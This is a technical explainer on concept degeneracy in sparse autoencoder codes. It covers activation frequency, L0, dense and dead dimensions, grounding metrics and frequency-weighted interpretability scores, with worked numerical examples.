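# Concept degeneracy in sparse codes: why a few dimensions fire on most inputs, how this is detected, and what reduces it

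## Sparse codes, activation frequency and overused dimensions

A sparse code describes an input with a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. An image, for example, shows only a few of the many objects it could show, so naming those few describes much of the image. Neuroscientists have used the same idea to explain how the early visual cortex represents images, and machine learning researchers use it to find structure in unlabelled data. Each position in the list is a code dimension (also called a latent, feature, neuron or atom), and a dimension fires on an input when its number is above zero. Researchers hope that each dimension will stand for one concept, so that readers can tell what an input contains from the dimensions that fired.

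A few dimensions of a sparse code often fire on a large share of inputs. For example, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that a very small number of dimensions fired on almost all of 500,000 sampled data points. This overuse defeats part of the purpose of the code, because seeing such a dimension fire gives the reader almost no information about the input. Concept degeneracy occurs when an overused dimension also represents several distinct concepts, so that its firing no longer identifies any of them.

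Most of the evidence on overuse comes from language and vision models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, apparently because networks encode more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to rewrite these vectors as sparse codes.

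### How a sparse autoencoder makes a code

The older method, sparse coding, treats each data vector $x$ as a mixture of a few directions from a fixed stock, the dictionary. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write its objective as

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0} \; \sum_x \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, $z$ is the code for $x$, and $R(z)$ is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse. Standard ways of solving this use an iterative search. An SAE replaces the search with a single layer of a neural network, which computes the code in one pass. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a basic SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

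$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is one activation vector with $d$ entries, and $z$ is its code with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder first subtracts $b_{\text{pre}}$, a learned vector that centres the data. It then takes the dot product of the result with each of the $n$ rows of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds the corresponding offset from $b_{\text{enc}}$, which gives each code dimension a score. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, which produces the zeros in the code.

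The decoder maps the sparse code back to the model's activation space. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in that space, and the columns together form the dictionary. If only dimensions 12 and 407 fire on a token, with values 3.1 and 0.8, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b_{\text{pre}}$ plus 3.1 times column 12 plus 0.8 times column 407.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make one quantity small:

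$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second adds up the sizes of the code's entries and pushes them towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the designer will give up for a sparser code. The sum of the sizes is a stand-in for the number of non-zero entries, which is what the designer wants to keep low. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also shrinks entries that ought to stay large. They prefer a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Another common variant, JumpReLU, zeroes every score below a learned threshold.

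Neither term of the loss involves concepts, yet some dimensions are easy to recognise. Hindupur and colleagues list examples from earlier work that fire for the Golden Gate Bridge, for Hebrew script and, in vision models, for barbers. But an autoencoder can do well on both training goals without learning such recognisable dimensions. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active dimension per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a dictionary direction close to every possible vector, but its code would reveal no structure in the data.

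### Activation frequency and L0

Two counts describe how a code uses its dimensions. Take $N$ inputs and write $\mathbf{1}[z_j(x_i) > 0]$ for a quantity that equals 1 if dimension $j$ fires on input $i$ and 0 if it does not. The activation frequency of dimension $j$ is the share of inputs on which it fires:

$$p_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_j(x_i) > 0].$$

L0 is the average number of dimensions that fire on an input. To compute it, count the active dimensions on each input and average over the inputs. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so

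$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_j(x_i) > 0] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j.$$

L0 is therefore the sum of all the activation frequencies, and the mean frequency is $L_0/n$. In a code with 32,768 dimensions and an L0 of 128, which are typical values for the codes Gao and colleagues trained, the average dimension fires on about 0.4% of tokens.

The sum does not determine how the firing is distributed across dimensions. Consider two codes with eight dimensions each and an L0 of 1.6. In code A, every dimension has a frequency of 0.2. In code B, dimension 1 fires on 95% of inputs, and the other seven fire on about 9.3% each. Both codes can still have the same number of active dimensions on every input. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, 60 activate two dimensions and 40 activate one, for 160 firings in total. Code A spreads these evenly, with 20 per dimension. In code B, dimension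 1 fires with one other dimension on 60 inputs and alone on 35, and one of the other seven fires alone on the remaining 5.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of dimension 1 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Frequency of each other dimension | 0.20 | about 0.093 |
| L0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Most dimensions active on any input | 2 | 2 |
| Share of all firings due to dimension 1 | 12.5% | 59% |

No input ever uses more than two dimensions in either code, and yet code B relies on the same dimension nearly every time. The cost shows in what a reader can infer. When dimension 1 fires in code A, the reader can rule out 80 of the 100 inputs; in code B, only 5. In the units of information theory, where an event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, the firing is worth about 2.3 bits in code A and 0.07 in code B. (The silence of dimension 1 in code B would be quite informative, but it happens on one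 input in twenty.)

The distinction predates the current work on language models. In *Sparse Filtering*, a paper on learning features from images and speech, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues (2011) separated "population sparsity", meaning few active features per example, from "lifetime sparsity", meaning that each feature is active on few examples. They added "high dispersal", which requires all features to be about equally active. Codes A and B have the same population sparsity, but code B lacks dispersal. Ngiam and colleagues did not consider dispersal strictly necessary for a good code, but they found that enforcing it prevented degenerate solutions in which the same features were always active. They gave principal component analysis as an example of a method without dispersal. It describes data along its directions of greatest variation, and the dimensions for the largest of these are almost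 always active. They measured activity as a feature's mean squared value, which can be the same for a dimension that fires faintly on every input and one that fires strongly on a few, even though their activation frequencies differ.

### Dense, merged, dead and absorbed dimensions

A dense dimension is one with a high activation frequency. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) counts a dimension as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. This cutoff is a convention that suits wide codes. If the mean frequency is 0.4%, a dimension at 10% fires about 26 times as often as the average one. The cutoff doesn't suit the eight-dimension example, where every dimension of code A would count as dense.

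A dimension's density is how often it fires, while merging concerns which inputs it fires on. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, and a dimension as the set of inputs on which it fires. A dimension merges concepts when its set covers several unrelated ones. Density and merging can each occur without the other. A dimension that merges three rare topics, each present on one token in a thousand, fires on at most 0.3% of tokens, which is far from dense. Conversely, Sun and colleagues found a dimension in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, that fires on 16% of tokens but has a simple effect on the model's output. Of the 100 tokens whose scores it shifts most, 99 begin with the letter T. Concept degeneracy requires both high frequency and merging, so a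 frequency count alone cannot establish it.

Dead dimensions, by contrast, never or almost never fire, though definitions vary. Gao and colleagues call a dimension dead if it has not fired in the last 10 million tokens, while *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data, counts dimensions that never fire across its evaluation set. A dead dimension tends to stay dead because training gives its encoder weights no corrective signal when it does not fire. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of dimensions die. When they used a particular initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead dimensions to reconstruct the remaining error, 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports a lower rate, with at most 3 dead dimensions among 16,384.

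Death and overuse are different faults, but dead dimensions raise the mean activation frequency of the rest. If $m$ of the $n$ dimensions are dead, the others account for all of $L_0$, so their mean frequency rises from $L_0/n$ to $L_0/(n-m)$. With 90% dead, it is ten times as high. The term "dead" is not always used for inactive dimensions. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies it to a small set of features that fire on every example, which is an extreme case of overuse.

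In feature absorption, a specific dimension fires in place of a more general one on the inputs the specific one covers. For example, a dimension for animals might not fire on dogs because a dimension for dogs fires instead. This leaves gaps in the general dimension, which differs from merging many concepts into one dimension.

### Grounding

Whether a dimension stands for a concept depends on its grounding, meaning how well its firing agrees with a concept that people named independently of the code. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have. The dimension can then be scored as a detector for the concept. Precision is the share of the dimension's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the dimension fires. *SynthSAEBench* computes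 both scores exactly for every dimension, which is possible because the true features of its artificial data are known.

Precision and recall both matter. Gao and colleagues recall a case in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "fires on every *stop*" still scored highly because the scoring method weighted recall far more than precision. If a dimension fires on a share $p$ of inputs and a concept is present on a smaller share $q$, the precision cannot exceed $q/p$, so a dense dimension can be well grounded only in something common. For example, dimension 1 of code B, which fires on 95% of inputs, can reach a precision of at most about 5% for a concept present on one input in twenty.

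Sun and colleagues contrast a well-grounded dimension with a poorly grounded one. They cite the Golden Gate Bridge dimension, found in Anthropic's model Claude, as having a fixed meaning, because the bridge has a name independent of the code and anyone can check whether a passage is about it. Dimension 7541 in the middle of Gemma 2 2B has no such meaning. It appeared to follow casino facts in one text and healthcare in another. To test whether its topic really changed between contexts, Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards this dimension or its opposite partner, then used a second language model to judge which of the two the resulting text resembled. When the judge compared the text with examples from the same context, 4% of cases were unclear, compared with 71% when the examples came from other contexts. The dimension evidently affects the text, but no single named concept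 describes it across contexts.

Poor grounding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is measured against human labels. These labels reflect the choices and biases of the people who made them, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) concedes while arguing for their use. Zhang and colleagues go further. In their account, whether a dimension merges several concepts depends on human vocabulary, since the set of inputs on which it fires is itself a kind of concept, even if no one has a word for it.

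### Three accounts of overuse

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) interprets a high-frequency dimension as either a common concept or uninterpretable noise. Researchers disagree about which is typical and why. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025) blame the training objective. A penalty on L0 depends only on the average frequency, so it permits some dimensions to fire constantly if others fire rarely, and they add a term that is quadratic in frequency. Sun and colleagues hold that many dense dimensions carry real signals that the model itself keeps active on a large share of tokens, such as a word's position in its sentence. A third explanation is that an overused dimension merges several concepts that should have separate dimensions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) traces this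 error to an L0 set too low for the data, which lets the autoencoder reconstruct better by mixing concepts that tend to occur together.

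## How overuse is measured, and what maximum activation frequency can show

The three accounts disagree about the cause of overuse, but each starts from a count of how often dimensions fire. The simplest summary of that count is the maximum activation frequency,

$$p_{\max} = \max_{1 \le j \le n} p_j,$$

which is the activation frequency of the busiest dimension in the code. It is 0.20 for code A in the eight-dimension example and 0.95 for code B, although the two have the same L0.

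Maximum activation frequency is a summary statistic with no standard cutoff. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar term, "maximum activation rate", for a training target. The paper sets this target at 10% and penalises dimensions that exceed it, but the penalty does not guarantee that every dimension stays within the target. With one of the paper's seven language models, the extracted concepts fired on 10.13% of sentences on average, so at least one concept must have exceeded the target.

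### Taking the measurement

A dimension's activation frequency is the share of inputs on which it fires, so the first step is to choose the inputs. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures sparsity on 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens of web text. It excludes the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some autoencoders never saw them in training, which leaves about 4 million tokens at most. The kind of text also matters, since a dimension for Python code will fire often in a programming corpus and almost never in a news corpus.

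The measured frequency also depends on whether activations are counted per token or per passage. Suppose a dimension fires on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it fires at least once in a passage of 128 tokens is $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or 72%. The same dimension looks rare per token but dense per passage, so frequencies that use different units are not comparable.

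The next choice is the value above which a dimension counts as firing. The usual threshold is zero, and Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, count any non-zero value. This treats a barely positive value and a very large one alike. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), a study of a model that matches images with text, counts a concept as active only above 0.01. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a much higher threshold, the median of all positive values pooled across dimensions and inputs. This keeps at most half of the firings, so in a TopK code with $n$ dimensions the mean frequency drops from $k/n$ to at most $k/(2n)$.

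Changing the threshold can affect a single dimension's activation frequency far more than the mean. Suppose one dimension fires on 90% of inputs but exceeds the pooled median on only 5%, while another fires on 60% and exceeds the median whenever it fires. Raising the threshold from zero to the median lowers the maximum frequency from 0.90 to 0.60, because the first dimension falls to 0.05 and the second stays at 0.60. A reported maximum therefore means little without its threshold, and computing it at two thresholds shows whether the busiest dimension mostly fires faintly.

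A dimension's activation frequency is the number of inputs on which it passes the threshold, divided by $N$. The maximum activation frequency is the largest of these values across all dimensions. Recording which dimension has the largest value is useful because someone can then look at the inputs on which it fires.

The maximum should be read beside a histogram of all the frequencies, usually on a logarithmic scale because they can range from one in a million to one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) gives such a histogram for a code with 4,096 dimensions, of which 32 are active on each token. The mean frequency is 0.0078, which matches the 32/4,096 set by the TopK rule. This confirms that the rule works as intended, but the mean would be the same if a handful of dimensions fired on every token. Only the right-hand end of the histogram can show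 whether they do. The median is also insensitive to a few overused dimensions. In the CLIP study, each concept was active on 516 images on average, and the median was 494. These figures suggest fairly even use, but one concept active on every image would hardly change either of them.

A histogram can also show that a high maximum frequency comes from only a few dimensions. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the vision model DINO, found three dimensions that fired across the entire dataset, giving a maximum frequency of 1, while the rest of the code was highly selective.

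### Sampling error

A frequency measured on a sample will differ somewhat from the true one. If the inputs are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the standard error is 0.003, so a dimension that truly fires on 10% of inputs will usually have a measured frequency between 9.4% and 10.6%.

Tokens from the same text are not independent, however. A dimension for cookery may fire dozens of times in one recipe and not at all in the next fifty documents, so further tokens from the recipe add little information about how common cookery is. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they sample whole households instead of individuals, and they usually correct for it by multiplying the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Here $m$ is the number of tokens per text and $\rho$ is the correlation between firings in the same text.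 With 128 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 13.7, and the standard error rises from 0.003 to 0.011. If the tokens in each text always fired together, 10,000 tokens would give no more information than 78 independent observations, and the error would be 0.034. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of whole texts, rather than single tokens, gives a realistic error without requiring an estimate of $\rho$.

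The maximum has a small upward bias, because the largest of many noisy estimates is likely to have a positive error. If 1,000 dimensions all had a true frequency of 0.1 and independent errors of 0.003, the largest estimate would be about 0.11. Choosing the dimension with the highest frequency on one half of the data and measuring its frequency on the other half removes the bias.

Sampling error matters little for a dimension that fires on 95% of inputs, and a sample the size of *SAEBench*'s keeps it small even for one that fires on 10%. Measuring rare dimensions takes far more data. A dimension that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 10,000 tokens, and would then look dead.

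### One frequency, two kinds of dimension

Even a perfectly measured maximum leaves open why the dimension fires so often. Suppose a dimension fires whenever any of ten independent concepts is present, and each concept is present on 10% of inputs. It stays silent only if all ten are absent, so its frequency is

$$p = 1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65.$$

Its recall for each concept is 1, since it never misses one. Its precision is poor, because any given concept is present on only $0.1/0.65$, or 15%, of the inputs on which it fires. The usual way to combine the two scores is F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high:

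$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.15 \times 1}{0.15 + 1} = 0.27.$$

Now take a dimension that fires exactly when a single concept is present, where that concept is present on 65% of inputs. It has the same frequency as the first dimension and an F1 of 1. The maximum activation frequency is 0.65 for both, even though the first dimension is a clear case of concept degeneracy and the second is as well grounded as a dimension can be.

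| Independent concepts merged, each on 10% of inputs | Activation frequency | Precision for any one | F1 for any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The number of merged concepts can be worked out from the frequencies in the table only because the concepts are independent and equally common. The merged dimension for ten concepts would fire on every input if they never occurred together, but on only 10% of inputs if they always did. In the second case, its frequency could not distinguish it from a dimension for a single concept. A dimension that merges rare concepts can fire well below the usual cutoff for density, as in the earlier example of three rare topics, and still match each concept even less well. For example, merging ten independent concepts that each occur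 on one input in a thousand gives an F1 of 0.18.

Looking at the inputs that activate each dimension distinguishes the two cases, which frequency alone cannot do. In 100 randomly chosen firings of the ten-concept dimension, each concept will appear about 15 times, whereas the single common concept will appear in all 100 firings of its own dimension. The firings need to be chosen at random because, if one of the ten concepts activates the dimension more strongly than the others, a list of the strongest examples may contain only that concept, and the dimension will seem to represent nothing else.

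The frequency does set a limit on how good a match can be. For a concept present on a smaller share $q$ of inputs (its base rate), precision cannot exceed $q/p$ and recall cannot exceed 1, so

$$F_1 \le \frac{2q}{p+q}.$$

A dimension with a frequency of 0.65 can therefore reach an F1 of 0.8 only for a concept present on at least 43% of inputs. If no concept on a list is that common, we can conclude without inspecting the dimension that it is not well grounded in any of them. A high maximum frequency can therefore rule out good grounding in the listed concepts if their base rates are known. It can't establish merging, because the dimension may follow a common concept that the list omits.

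The frequency of real concepts is mostly unknown, but artificial data shows that a dense dimension can correctly represent a common feature. The true features in *SynthSAEBench* have base rates between 0.0005 and 0.4. An autoencoder that perfectly recovered the most common one would have a dimension that fires on 40% of inputs, four times the 10% threshold.

### What one maximum leaves out

The maximum activation frequency also doesn't show how many other dimensions fire nearly as often. Suppose two codes each have 32,768 dimensions and an L0 of 32. In the first, one dimension fires on half of the inputs and all the others are rare. In the second, twenty dimensions each fire on 40% of inputs. The first code has the higher maximum, 0.5 against 0.4, but its one frequent dimension accounts for only 0.5 of the 32 firings on an average input, under 2%. The twenty frequent dimensions in the second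 code account for 8 of the 32, a quarter, and at least one of them will fire on nearly every input.

Counting the dimensions above a cutoff is the obvious complement, so *SAEBench* includes the percentage of high-frequency dimensions among its basic measurements. The cutoff varies between studies. Sun and colleagues used 10%, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in their work on penalising frequency, also wanted to suppress dimensions above about 10%. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests methods for writing text that activates a chosen dimension, discarded dimensions above 2% as "extremely common". For its finer grades of density, it scaled the cutoffs to the size of the autoencoders, making them about eight times lower for the wider of its two families. This is sensible because the mean frequency at a given L0 falls as the code gets wider.

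Expressing the count as a percentage of all dimensions can make overuse look negligible. Twenty dimensions out of 32,768 are only 0.06%, but they account for 25% of all firings (the sum of their frequencies divided by L0). The share of firings is closer to what a reader of the code sees.

Neither figure measures how strongly the dimensions fire. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure this using dominance, which is a dimension's value on an input divided by the sum of all the values in the code. They examined more than 600 autoencoders with between 4,000 and 128,000 dimensions. In the median case, the ten most frequent dimensions supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some cases more than 30%. If all dimensions contributed equally, ten would supply 0.25% in the smallest of these codes and less in the larger ones. Activation is therefore concentrated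 in the most frequent dimensions, though only moderately in a typical autoencoder, and this result alone does not show whether merging has occurred.

### Counting concepts instead of inputs

Activation frequency counts inputs. Degeneracy is about concepts, and where labelled data exists it is possible to count those directly. Take a list of $C$ named concepts, find for each concept $c$ the dimension $b(c)$ that detects it best, for example by F1, and count how many concepts chose each dimension:

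$$M_j = \#\{c : b(c) = j\}.$$

The share of concepts that use dimension $j$ is $M_j/C$, and its maximum over all dimensions is a concept-side counterpart to $p_{\max}$. If the list has 100 concepts and no other dimension responds to the ten in the earlier example, the merged dimension has a share of 10%. The dimension for one common concept has a share of 1%, so this measure separates the two dimensions that activation frequency could not.

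To show that concepts share a dimension, the matching must start from the concepts and allow several to be matched to the same dimension. *SynthSAEBench* starts from the dimensions and pairs each with its best-matching true feature. A merged dimension then gets one partner, and its low precision shows that something is wrong, but the matching does not record the other nine concepts. Choi and colleagues pair learned and true dimensions one to one, maximising total similarity. This suits their aim of testing whether an autoencoder recovers a known dictionary, but it never matches two concepts to the same dimension, so it cannot count how many share one.

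Matching each concept to the dimension with the highest F1 can also make a dictionary that lacks many concepts look like one that has merged them, because every concept has a best match even if no dimension represents it. A dimension that fires on all inputs has perfect recall for every concept, and its F1 is 0.18 for a concept present on 10% of inputs. If no other dimension scores higher, the concept is assigned to that dimension. Discarding all matches with an F1 below, say, 0.5 would remove these cases, but it would also remove the ten-concept dimension, whose F1 is 0.27. Dividing precision by the concept's base rate is a better check. The result is 1 for a dimension that fires independently of the concept and 1.5 for the ten-concept dimension, whose firing makes each of its concepts somewhat more likely.

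The count also depends on how the list divides up concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models store many concepts as curves or surfaces rather than single directions, with the days of the week arranged in a circle. An autoencoder can capture such a shape well by using the same small group of dimensions at every point, with values that change smoothly from point to point. If each passage mentions one day and all seven days are equally common, a dimension in the group fires on every passage, so its precision for Monday is 1/7 and its F1 is 0.25, slightly lower than in the ten-concept example. If the list has a separate entry for each day, seven concepts count as sharing a dimension, even though the group's values together identify the day. If the list has the single entry "day of the week", no sharing is counted.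 Shared use is therefore evidence of degeneracy only when the concepts are unrelated, or when neither the firings nor the values distinguish them.

Other concept-side measures show how much of a list of concepts the code covers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares sparse codes with the concepts of a second network trained to predict human labels, and reports coverage of those concepts, F1, and the agreement between the two sets of directions. In its tests, allowing more active dimensions improved coverage and F1, but the directions agreed best in sparser codes.

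### Dead and duplicated dimensions

A fall in the maximum frequency is not always an improvement. Suppose a dimension fires on 60% of inputs, and a new training run replaces it with three dimensions that have the same decoder direction and each fire on a different third of those inputs. The maximum frequency among these dimensions falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and L0 does not change. If the split follows no recognisable distinction, the three dimensions tell a reader no more than the original one did.

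Choi and colleagues define two counts that help to catch such cases. They call a dimension dead if its activation frequency is below $10^{-6}$, which on the 20 million tokens of their language data means fewer than 20 firings. To find duplicates, they compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After removing the dead dimensions, they group the others so that every pair within a group exceeds a similarity threshold. The condition on every pair prevents long chains in which each direction resembles its neighbour but the two ends have little in common. Every member of a group of two or more counts as duplicated. They repeat this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and average the four counts, so that the result does not hang on one arbitrary choice. The usable fraction of the dictionary is then

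$$1 - \frac{N_{\text{dead}} + \bar{N}_{\text{dup}}}{n}.$$

Eliminating dead dimensions can increase the number of duplicated ones. Choi and colleagues trained codes with 12,288 dimensions on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using an iterative search in place of an encoder. The plain version left 9,767 dimensions dead and 2,144 duplicated, so only 3% were usable. When they re-estimated the values of the active dimensions without the sparsity penalty, no dimensions were dead, but 3,191 were duplicated and 74% were usable. Adding a penalty on similar directions that fire together brought both counts to zero. The number of dead dimensions alone would not distinguish the last two versions.

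Dead dimensions raise the mean frequency of the rest and may also make them more likely to merge concepts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that a dictionary of 32,000 dimensions with 70% dead can represent at most 9,600 concepts, and suggests that the live dimensions may have to mix concepts to compensate.

The usable fraction understates the number of distinct directions, because it counts every member of a duplicate group as unusable even though one member would be enough to represent the group. It also does not detect overuse. A dimension that fires on every input is not dead and is usually not duplicated, so a code can have a usable fraction of 100% and a maximum frequency of 1.

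Dimensions with similar decoder directions can also fire on mostly different inputs. Zhang and Wang describe a pair in another autoencoder for Pythia-160M with a decoder similarity of 0.74. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the test sample, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its output. Zhang and Wang call this pattern sharding, because one direction is split among dimensions that fire in different contexts. A measure of overuse can account for sharding by treating the dimensions as a group and computing the share of inputs on which any of them fires. The three dimensions at 0.2 would then count as one direction at 0.6, and the split would no longer lower the maximum.

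### Weighting interpretability by frequency

The remaining question is how much an uninterpretable dense dimension should count against a code. Labelled concepts are often unavailable, so researchers commonly use a language model to estimate interpretability. Smith and colleagues give the model text on which a dimension fires at various strengths, along with some on which it does not fire. The model writes an explanation, then uses it to predict how strongly the dimension fires on new passages. The score $s_j$ is the rank correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

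The traditional summary is the plain average of the scores over all dimensions, which gives a dimension that fires on half of all tokens the same weight as one that fires on one in a million. Smith and colleagues recommend plotting a second average beside it, in which each dimension counts in proportion to its frequency:

$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad S_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_j p_j s_j}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

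The weighted average is the expected score of the dimension in a randomly chosen firing. It measures how interpretable the active dimensions tend to be when someone runs text through the model.

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad code. Most of its dimensions each detect one bigram, a specific pair of adjacent tokens, and are easy to explain. The few others, as many as there are entries in the model's activation vector, do the rest of the reconstruction and have no meaning. If 32,000 bigram dimensions score 1, and 768 others score 0 and each fire on half of all tokens, the uniform average is 0.98. The weighted average is below 0.003, because a token completes only one bigram, so at most one bigram dimension fires on it, alongside an average of 384 meaningless ones.

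An L0 of nearly 400 would reveal the problem in that code without any scoring. L0 does not reveal the problem in the milder case, where the code has 32,768 dimensions, an L0 of 32, and twenty dimensions that each fire on 40% of inputs. Suppose those twenty score 0.1 and all the others score 0.8. The uniform average is 0.80 to two decimal places, but the average weighted by activation frequency is 0.63, because the twenty account for a quarter of all activations. In DeepMind's own comparison of training methods, the weighted averages showed a clear pattern that the uniform averages did not.

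Frequency weights also depend on the corpus, so dimensions that fire often in conversations count for more if the test data consists of conversations. The scores are also least reliable for the dimensions with the largest weights. Zhang and Wang observe that if the test asks only whether a dimension fires, a dimension that fires on nearly 100% of inputs leaves almost no negative examples, so the test does not penalize an explanation that is far too broad. A very rare dimension has the opposite problem. If it responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles on 0.01% of tokens, a random test set may mention neither, and an explanation that covers only Socrates will score perfectly by predicting that the dimension never fires.

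Their alternative tests whether an explanation predicts how strongly a dimension activates, rather than whether it fires. For each dimension, they sort inputs into low, medium and high activation, show a language model the explanation and one input from each group, and ask it to order the three inputs by activation. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial dimensions by swapping the medium and high examples, which doesn't change which inputs make a dimension fire. The correct explanation scored higher in all 80 cases, compared with at most 22 for methods that tested only whether a dimension fires.

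They then grouped dimensions by dominance rather than by frequency. Across the autoencoders they tested, the model ordered the examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of dimensions and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but it persisted among dimensions with similar firing frequencies, so frequency alone does not explain why dominant dimensions are harder to interpret.

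## The view that the training objective is at fault, and penalties on frequency

Codes A and B have the same L0, so a penalty on L0 is equally large for both, even though their maximum activation frequencies are very different. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this fact to argue that dense dimensions form because the usual training objective penalizes them too little, and that a different penalty can remove most of them.

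### Why an L0 penalty permits overuse

An autoencoder trains on batches of inputs. Write $B$ for the number of inputs in a batch and $\hat p_j$ for the share of them on which dimension $j$ fires. Since L0 is the sum of the activation frequencies, the average L0 penalty on the batch is

$$ \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat p_j \;=\; \lambda\, n\,\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean of the $n$ frequencies. The spread of the frequencies does not appear in the last expression. If one dimension's frequency rises by 0.3 while 300 others each fall by 0.001, the mean stays the same and so does the penalty.

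The derivative with respect to each $\hat p_j$ is $\lambda$, whatever the value of $\hat p_j$. Activating a dimension on an input therefore lowers the total loss whenever it reduces that input's squared reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$, regardless of how many other inputs the dimension fires on. If most activation vectors lean somewhat towards one direction, a dimension for that direction will reduce the error by more than $\lambda$ on most inputs and become dense.

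Smith and colleagues note that TopK autoencoders have the same gap. The TopK rule fixes the mean frequency across dimensions, but the same dimension can still take one of the $k$ places on every input.

The derivation shows that the penalty allows dense dimensions, but not that they are useless. A dense dimension survives training only if it helps with reconstruction, and it might help because the model itself keeps some signal active on most tokens. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that dense dimensions represent something real.

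### Penalties computed on one input at a time

Any penalty computed from one input's code at a time has this weakness if it treats all dimensions alike. Sorting each input's values separately, so that the largest goes in dimension 1, the next largest in dimension 2, and so on, changes only the positions of the values. Each input therefore keeps the same L0, the same L1 (the sum of its values) and the same entropy, $-\sum_j q_j \log q_j$, where $q_j$ is dimension $j$'s share of the input's total activation. Low entropy means that a few dimensions hold most of that total.

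In code A, sorting leaves dimension 1 firing on all 100 inputs, dimension 2 firing on the 60 that activate two dimensions, and the other six dead. L0 is still 1.6, but the maximum activation frequency rises from 0.20 to 1. A more extreme code activates only dimension 1 on every input. Its L0 is 1 and its entropy is 0, the lowest possible values for a code that activates something on every input.

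Sorting would ruin the reconstruction, because the single decoder direction for dimension 1 would have to help reconstruct inputs with nothing in common. Reconstruction error is therefore the only term in such a loss that can prevent overuse.

Anthropic's January 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread uses a more elaborate penalty of the same type, the sum of $\tanh(c\, z_j \|W_{\text{dec},j}\|)$ over the dimensions, where $\|W_{\text{dec},j}\|$ is the length of the decoder column and $c$ is a constant. Since tanh rises from 0 towards 1, the sum is close to the number of active dimensions, except that weakly active ones count for less than one. If the decoder columns all have the same length, sorting leaves this penalty unchanged too.

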